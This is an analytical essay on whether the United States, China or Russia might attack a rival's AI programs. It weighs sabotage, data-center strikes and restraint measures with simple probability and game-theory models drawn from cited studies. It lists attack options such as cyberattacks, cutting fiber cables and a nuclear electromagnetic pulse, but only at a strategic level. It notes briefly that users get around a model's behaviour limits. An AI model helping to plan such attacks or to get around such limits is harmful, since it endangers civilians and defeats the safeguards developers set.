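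Some Chinese experts also doubt that today's methods can produce superintelligence. Delaney thinks such skepticism is more common among influential people in China than in the United States. If the skeptics are wrong, China could spend years on other approaches and then find that the United States had already reached superintelligence.

It is less clear how China views the relationship between American companies and their government. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writings about AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. In those writings, Chinese researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. By that logic, a breakthrough at any American laboratory would look like a military threat. But Mueller suggests Chinese leaders might doubt whether Washington could control an AGI that a private company had built.

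These are mostly outsiders' readings of public statements, which are unlikely to reveal what Chinese leaders discuss in private or what their military is preparing for. They also describe opinion before the American lead on the Artificial Analysis index widened in late 2026. Opinion could change quickly after a dramatic demonstration, such as an American cyberattack that Chinese defenders could not explain. Delaney expects China to become much more aware of AI's implications in the coming years, but thinks its officials may still struggle to take talk of a decisive strategic advantage seriously.

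The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI. Their leaders discussed it in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS. It was on the agenda again when Xi Jinping visited the White House in September (Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). These talks could help China judge American progress and intentions, but they could also make Chinese leaders more alarmed about AI.

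### Could American restraint keep China's fear low enough?

China's fear depends on whether it expects the United States to gain an AI advantage and what it expects the United States to do with it. Patell and Guest use "restraint" to mean a U.S. strategy of not threatening adversaries' survival, even if AI made this easy. They see it as a way to protect the United States from a preventive attack rather than as a favor to its rivals.

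To make a promise of restraint credible, a measure has to make breaking it impossible or damaging to the United States. In many disputes, a government can show that it is sincere by making a sacrifice that an insincere one would refuse to make. Patell and Guest argue that this fails here, because an aggressive United States would have even more to gain from avoiding a preventive attack than a restrained one, and would therefore make the same sacrifice.

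Under one of the more ambitious proposals, the United States would place a large number of AI chips in escrow in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. The United States might try to recover them by force, but it would then have to strike the rival and the host at the same time.

The United States could also limit what its AI systems would do. Developers already write specifications for how a model should behave, and these could include respect for other countries' sovereignty. But users often find ways around such limits, and China would have to be sure that the United States had no secret models without them. An AI system that refused to plan an attack might still help with ordinary research that led to new weapons.

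Changes in American law might be easier to arrange. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike, making a sudden attack harder to carry out and more politically damaging. Patell and Guest warn that the wording would matter. A failed 2014 bill covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an attack by AI-enabled weapons might involve no troops in combat and be over in hours. Patell and Guest also suggest closer oversight of the military's most secret programs, but note that new rules for AI weapons could alarm China by implying that such weapons were on the way.

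Patell and Guest think no single measure would be enough, though several together might be. As long as China is uncertain about American capabilities and intentions, restraint only has to keep China's fear below the level at which it would attack.

Suppose China thinks there is a 70% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 70% chance that the United States would get it first if so, and a 60% chance that the United States would then use it against China. The overall danger is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 29%. In the first table, a laggard whose strike has a 50% chance of success, and who expects a loss of 0.04 from retaliation, attacks if the danger is above 23%. If restraint lowers the last estimate from 60% to 40%, the danger falls to about 20% and China does not attack. But if China were certain of the first two points, restraint would have to bring the last estimate below 23% to prevent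 an attack.

A militarily weaker rival needs less reassurance. If China expected a loss of 0.10 from retaliation, it would attack only if the danger was above 57%, so in the uncertain case it would hold back even without an American promise. Measures of restraint would matter most if China found a deniable way to strike at little loss to itself, because much less fear would then be enough to make it attack.

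Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could leave its assets in escrow only for a fixed period after reaching a certain level of AI. Rivals could use that time to improve their own AI or negotiate new arrangements. Regular diplomacy would also help, since each new government could renew the promise and American officials could check whether China still believed it.

### What does Delaney's 25% measure?

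Hendrycks and colleagues predict a sabotage standoff called mutual assured AI malfunction. To estimate the chance that it will slow American AI, Delaney breaks the argument into three premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold.

The first premise is that China will expect to be almost completely disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence. Delaney defines such disempowerment as the Communist Party losing power or China ceasing to be a great power, and gives the premise a probability of about 70%. The main reason for doubt is that nuclear deterrence might survive.

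The second is that China will then take action that delays American AI by at least six months, which Delaney gives about a 60% chance. The strategic case for sabotage seems strong to Delaney, but Chinese leaders might find it psychologically and institutionally difficult to start. A war over Taiwan would make it easier, because attacks on American territory would seem less extraordinary.

The third, also at about 60%, is that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%.

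The 25% is the chance that China's threats and attacks will slow American AI by at least six months. A cyberattack that did enough damage would count even without any fighting, but a failed missile strike would not, even though it could start a war. Because the third premise requires the United States to back down, the estimate mostly covers outcomes in which the two countries avoid a major war.

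The first two premises alone imply a 42% chance that China will carry out effective sabotage. In about 17% of all cases, the sabotage works but the United States does not back down. This 17% is the closest figure to a forecast of war, but some of those cases would also end without war, for example if the United States moved its AI projects underground and continued them.

The result depends heavily on the probability of the second premise, which seems too high for a militarily weaker China because cyberattacks may cause only a short delay and missile strikes would be very dangerous. If the chance of effective sabotage is 30%, the final figure falls to about 13%. The probability of the first premise may also be too high if Chinese experts continue to see the competition as gradual.

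| China expects disempowerment | China delays American AI by six months | The United States backs down | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 60% | 60% | 25% |
| 70% | 30% | 60% | 13% |
| 30% | 60% | 60% | 11% |
| 30% | 30% | 60% | 5% |

The premises also affect one another. Delaney notes that China will be less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. Someone who thinks American leaders would refuse to back down should therefore lower both the second and third estimates.

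Delaney accounts for the current military balance only indirectly, through China's fear of escalation and the limits of its missiles. The same logic is meant to apply if the United States and China swap places, or if Russia takes China's place. Delaney suggests that Russia might have more reason for sabotage because it has no other way to compete in AI. Russia may have a stronger motive, but a weaker state would still face the same problems of reaching its targets and surviving the response.

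### What do games and formal models add?

In the strategy game Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and technology companies in an AI race. Governments that see themselves falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying its most powerful AI, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). The game's developers have become more concerned about this over time. Axios describes this behavior among governments that are behind in general, without distinguishing militarily weak ones from strong ones.

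In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), the RAND researcher Philip Root uses game theory to study the same race. Root starts with a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would gain by cooperating. In this game, the United States and China would have the highest economic growth if they cooperated, but the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of preemptive strikes, and each addition makes the competition less stable. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes dangers both countries share, such as loss of control over AI or its spread to other groups.

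Root does not describe adding present military strength as a factor, but it could change the result. Suppose each country gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both use sabotage. If only one uses sabotage, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. These illustrative numbers are not Root's. Each country does better by using sabotage, whatever the other does.

Suppose that American retaliation lowers China's payoff by 1.5 whenever China uses sabotage, while China can't impose a similar penalty on the United States. If the United States cooperates, China gets 2.5 from sabotage and 3 from cooperating. If the United States uses sabotage, China gets 0.5 from also using it and 1 from holding back. China therefore does better by not sabotaging American AI in either case, but the United States still gains by sabotaging China's.

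## Is the AI leader more likely to attack than the laggard?

American military strength discourages a Chinese attack, but it also makes an American attack more practical. If the United States feared that China was about to overtake it in AI, it would fit the classic theory of preventive war, in which the state that expects to decline is the stronger military power.

The United States would then look much like the attackers that Levy and Copeland describe. It is the dominant state, it has the most influence to lose, and its military advantage over China is slowly shrinking. China also narrowed the AI gap for most of 2026. An American government that expected both trends to continue would think its odds in a war were better now than they would be in ten years.

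According to Mazarr, US officials and AI leaders have so far assumed that they are ahead and can stay there. Some of them also think the stakes are enormous. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a congressional commission's 2024 proposal for a program like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. A government that believes this and expects to win will probably race rather than attack. The danger of an attack would arise if it lost confidence in winning but still thought the winner would take everything.

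### Would a state attack to keep a monopoly on AGI?

In a May 2025 working paper, Burdette and Demelash asked whether a state might go to war to get the benefits of AGI for itself or to deny them to a rival. Drawing on three scenarios, they concluded that such a war is unlikely, but they think a state is more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, makes the same comparison for "preventive attacks", which would include strikes that stop short of war.

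Jack Clark (2025) quotes the four variables in their framework in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research. The table applies these variables to the United States and China.

| Variable | China attacks to prevent an American monopoly | The United States attacks to preserve its monopoly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected power shift | From inferiority to possible subjugation | From dominance to rough parity |
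| Effectiveness of an attack | Low against most sites in the United States, except perhaps by cyberattack | Higher, because American forces have a longer reach |
| Cost of an attack | Retaliation by stronger forces | Retaliation by weaker forces that include nuclear weapons |
| Perceived inevitability of conflict | High if China expects the United States to use its advantage | High if the United States expects China to use AGI against it |

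Burdette and Demelash define conflict in the last variable to include excessive demands that a rival might make once it was stronger, even if no war followed.

The current military balance affects the effectiveness and cost of an attack, though it isn't one of the four variables itself. A stronger state can reach more targets and has less to fear from retaliation. The finding compares attackers by their goals, not their strength, so it doesn't show that a militarily stronger state is more likely to attack.

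Clark takes the finding to mean that a state is more likely to attack if it is in the lead. But the finding is about a monopoly, and the United States is only months ahead of China in released models. The finding therefore applies less to the US position today than to one it might reach later.

There is good reason to expect an AGI monopolist to be more willing to attack than a laggard. The monopolist would know from its own system what AGI can do, whereas a laggard trying to prevent a monopoly has to act on forecasts.

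The monopolist might also use AGI to plan the attack, break into its rival's networks and defend itself afterward. The balance of forces before AGI would then poorly predict its chances of success. Even a militarily weaker state might become a plausible attacker if AGI strengthened its forces before its rival caught up.

Briefly delaying a rival may also be worth more to a leader than to a laggard. A leader that is a year away from a decisive advantage only has to hold its rival back for that year, while a laggard has to use the time to close a gap.

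A monopolist has less to fear from waiting than a laggard does. If its rival catches up, the monopolist will have to share power, while a laggard that waits could lose its independence. The monopolist can also slow its rival without using force, by withholding chips and guarding its models. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for four years and did not go to war to keep it.

Even a monopolist that could defeat its rival might decide that victory wasn't worth the losses. Delaney distinguishes a decisive strategic advantage, which makes a state almost certain to get its way, from an "overwhelming" one, which lets it do so with negligible losses. If the United States attacked with only a decisive advantage, it might still lose some cities to surviving Chinese missiles. It would also give up gains from trade and divert resources from its own rapid growth.

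Beliefs about AGI affect both kinds of attacker. Burdette and Demelash expect the risk to be highest if political leaders think AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, states may feel they have time to catch up. Even leaders who feared the worst would have to believe they could use force while "avoiding escalation to a general war" that could ruin them anyway, which is hard to believe about any attack on a nuclear power.

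### What if China were about to reach AGI first?

In the CNAS report *Superpowers and AGI*, Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, considers a case in which the United States would be the AI laggard but still the stronger military power.

Stokes assumes, rather than predicts, that AGI is imminent or already exists. The report examines the choices in four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, one alone has it, and both have it. The case for American intervention depends on China making a surprise breakthrough that puts it close to AGI or gets it there first.

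Stokes wants the government to study whether it could stop China by diplomacy, espionage, cyberattack or military force, including strikes on data centers before China has AGI, according to *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026) on the Chinese-language news site 华侨网. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Stokes as writing that a "laggard state" could sabotage the leader's AGI by physical infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes adds that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation".

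The CNAS report's formal recommendation is to run an exercise that tests "when and how the United States might intervene". The headline of the OECD's AI incident database entry, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), makes the proposal sound like a call to attack. The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026) is closer to what Stokes proposed.

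Stokes also warns that strikes would be the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, as quoted in the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*. Stokes writes that bombing "would cross a major threshold" in relations between the two countries.

Stokes also weakens the case for bombing by arguing that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. A state would have to apply it to valuable tasks at a reasonable cost, which might sometimes be unworkable. If China needed years to turn AGI into power, the United States would have time to respond in other ways. Stokes recommends preparing to steal or reverse engineer Chinese AGI, which would be much less dangerous than destroying it, but acknowledges that American intelligence agencies have not organized themselves to steal technological secrets in decades.

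The main criticism came from William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington nonprofit. He warned that strikes could start a war between two nuclear powers, and that attacking data centers over how China might use them in the future would be "the height of recklessness".

This objection is strongest when the evidence of danger is weak. Stokes tries to answer it by asking the Pentagon and the National Security Agency to work out in advance what intelligence would justify an attack. That would be useful, but it may not solve the problem, because Stokes admits that the four phases might blur together. The agencies could have a clear standard and still not know whether China had met it.

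Even discussing such strikes may affect what China does. 华侨网 concedes that a think tank's report is not government policy but argues that putting the idea into public debate creates a more hostile atmosphere. If Chinese leaders thought the United States would bomb them for getting ahead, they would have less reason to trust an American promise of restraint and more reason to hide and disperse their data centers. That would make it harder for Washington to judge China's progress.

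### Mazarr's case against preventive threats

Mazarr thinks that neither the leader nor the laggard should rely on threats of preventive attack. He builds on *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), and responds to the sabotage standoff that Hendrycks and colleagues propose.

One objection is that threats of preventive attack could speed up the race they are meant to slow. A state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could use it to block the attack, so each side would have a reason to move faster.

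Mazarr also thinks the comparison with the Cold War is backward. Nuclear deterrence was stable because neither superpower could destroy the other's ability to retaliate, so neither could gain by striking first. A sabotage standoff works only if each side can successfully strike first.

Unequal military capabilities add to this difficulty. If the United States could credibly threaten a conventional attack on China's data centers but China could not do the same, the standoff would restrain China much more than the United States. Chinese leaders might see this as an American veto over their AI development, with no comparable veto of their own.

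Mazarr argues that attacks on a rival would also do little about the more likely dangers, such as a terrorist using AI to create a pathogen or an AI system causing harm without being told to. Mazarr expects AI to advance unevenly, so neither side should face a single moment at which it loses everything.

Mazarr wants both governments to formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs, and suggests that the United States make this official doctrine. Both would also gather more intelligence on each other's progress, keep investing so that neither fell far behind, and make their societies more resilient. Mazarr accepts that there is too little trust for promises alone to work. The commitment problem also remains, because a promise not to attack would be hardest to believe when an attack looked most useful.

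The proposal depends heavily on AI progress being gradual. Mazarr concedes that leaders who expected a sudden, decisive advance might be tempted to attack, even if that expectation were wrong. But a sudden advance would not make threats reliable either, since an attacker would have little time to carry them out.

### Three changes of role

The earlier strike model can show how the temptation to attack differs between the leader and the laggard. Suppose again that a successful strike delays the rival's AI by two years. As before, s is the chance of success, H − L is the share of everything at stake that the attacker hopes to save, and c is a laggard's chance of catching up during the delay. If the leader attacks, c is instead its chance of making its lead permanent in that time.

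The last two columns show the highest risk of war the attacker would accept if it would lose 0.6 in a conventional war and 3 in a nuclear war. The inputs are illustrative.

| Attacker | s | H − L | c | Acceptable risk of conventional war | Acceptable risk of nuclear war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China, behind in AI and weaker in arms (the main case) | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.3 | 11% | 2% |
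| United States, ahead in both | 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.6 | 22% | 4% |
| United States, behind China in AI but stronger in arms | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.6 | 26% | 5% |
| Russia, behind in AI, with a large nuclear force | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0 | 3% | 0.6% |

An American government that is ahead in both AI and military power has less at stake than China does in the main case, because its worst outcome is parity. It would still accept about twice the risk, because its attack is more likely to succeed and it can make better use of the delay.

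The temptation to attack is greatest if China leads in AI while the United States remains militarily stronger. The United States would then fear domination, as the laggard, and have the forces to act on that fear. China would have little reason to start a war, since its position would improve with time, but it would have good reason to protect its data centers. This situation is unlikely for now because the United States leads in AI.

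#### Russia

Russia has far less AI of its own than China, so Delaney thinks it may have more reason for sabotage. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that Russia would not be reassured by American promises to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

But a delay is worth little to a state that cannot use it to catch up, so Russia accepts the least risk in the table. Russia might still gain if the delay let China catch up with the United States, since two rival AI powers could threaten Moscow less than a single dominant one. It could also leave the sabotage to China and benefit from the delay without taking the risk itself.

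Russia has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals, which would be harder for American AI to overcome than China's, so Russia should be less afraid of losing its deterrent. The arsenal would also make the United States more cautious about retaliating. Russia has so little AI industry to lose that threatening it would achieve little, so Washington would have to threaten something that mattered more to Moscow.

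Covert attacks would suit Russia best. Delaney's list of options includes hiring American criminals to cut fiber-optic cables or damage data centers' connections to the power grid. A far more extreme option on the list is to explode nuclear weapons high above the United States, creating an electromagnetic pulse that would damage electronics and power grids across much of the country. Delaney thinks a few explosions could set American AI back by years, and that the United States probably could not intercept every missile.

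Even so, Russia has little reason to attack under the model. If the attack were certain to succeed and delayed American AI by ten years, the gain would be 0.35 × 0.40 = 0.14. Russia could then accept a nuclear war risk of about 5%, but the risk from a nuclear attack on the United States would surely be much higher. Russia would be more likely to make its arsenal harder to disarm, or to automate launch decisions, which Rendall and colleagues think might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

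### Is military superiority enough?

Superior forces help an attacker much more in a conventional war than in a nuclear one. If American strength halved the expected losses from a conventional war with China, from 0.6 to 0.3, a United States ahead in both AI and military power could accept a 45% risk of such a war instead of 22%. It could still accept only a 4% risk of nuclear war, because its ships and aircraft would do little to protect its cities from the Chinese missiles that survived its attack.

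American superiority is also smallest where the fighting would probably take place. After a strike on its territory, China could attack American ships and bases in the western Pacific, where the two sides are roughly equal and American weapons stocks are low. It could reach those targets without crossing an ocean, which it would have to do to bomb data centers in Texas.

Destroying China's nuclear weapons in the same attack would turn a limited strike into an attempt to disarm a nuclear power, which Fearon considers very unlikely to work reliably. Washington might still consider it, since China keeps most of its warheads in storage. Even if Washington attacked only data centers, Chinese commanders might fear an attempt to disarm them and use their nuclear weapons before losing them.

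Stokes writes that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions", but Mazarr's doubts about hitting enough targets apply to an American attack too. China may have fewer critical sites than the United States, but it could rebuild in hardened or hidden locations.

The United States is more likely to use cyberattacks or covert sabotage than bombs, because American models are much better at hacking than Chinese ones and a hidden attack is less likely to start a war.

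But an AI leader has more to lose if sabotage becomes normal. The United States has far more computing power to protect than China does. If American sabotage led China to retaliate in kind, both countries' AI programs might slow down, and China could consider that a good trade.
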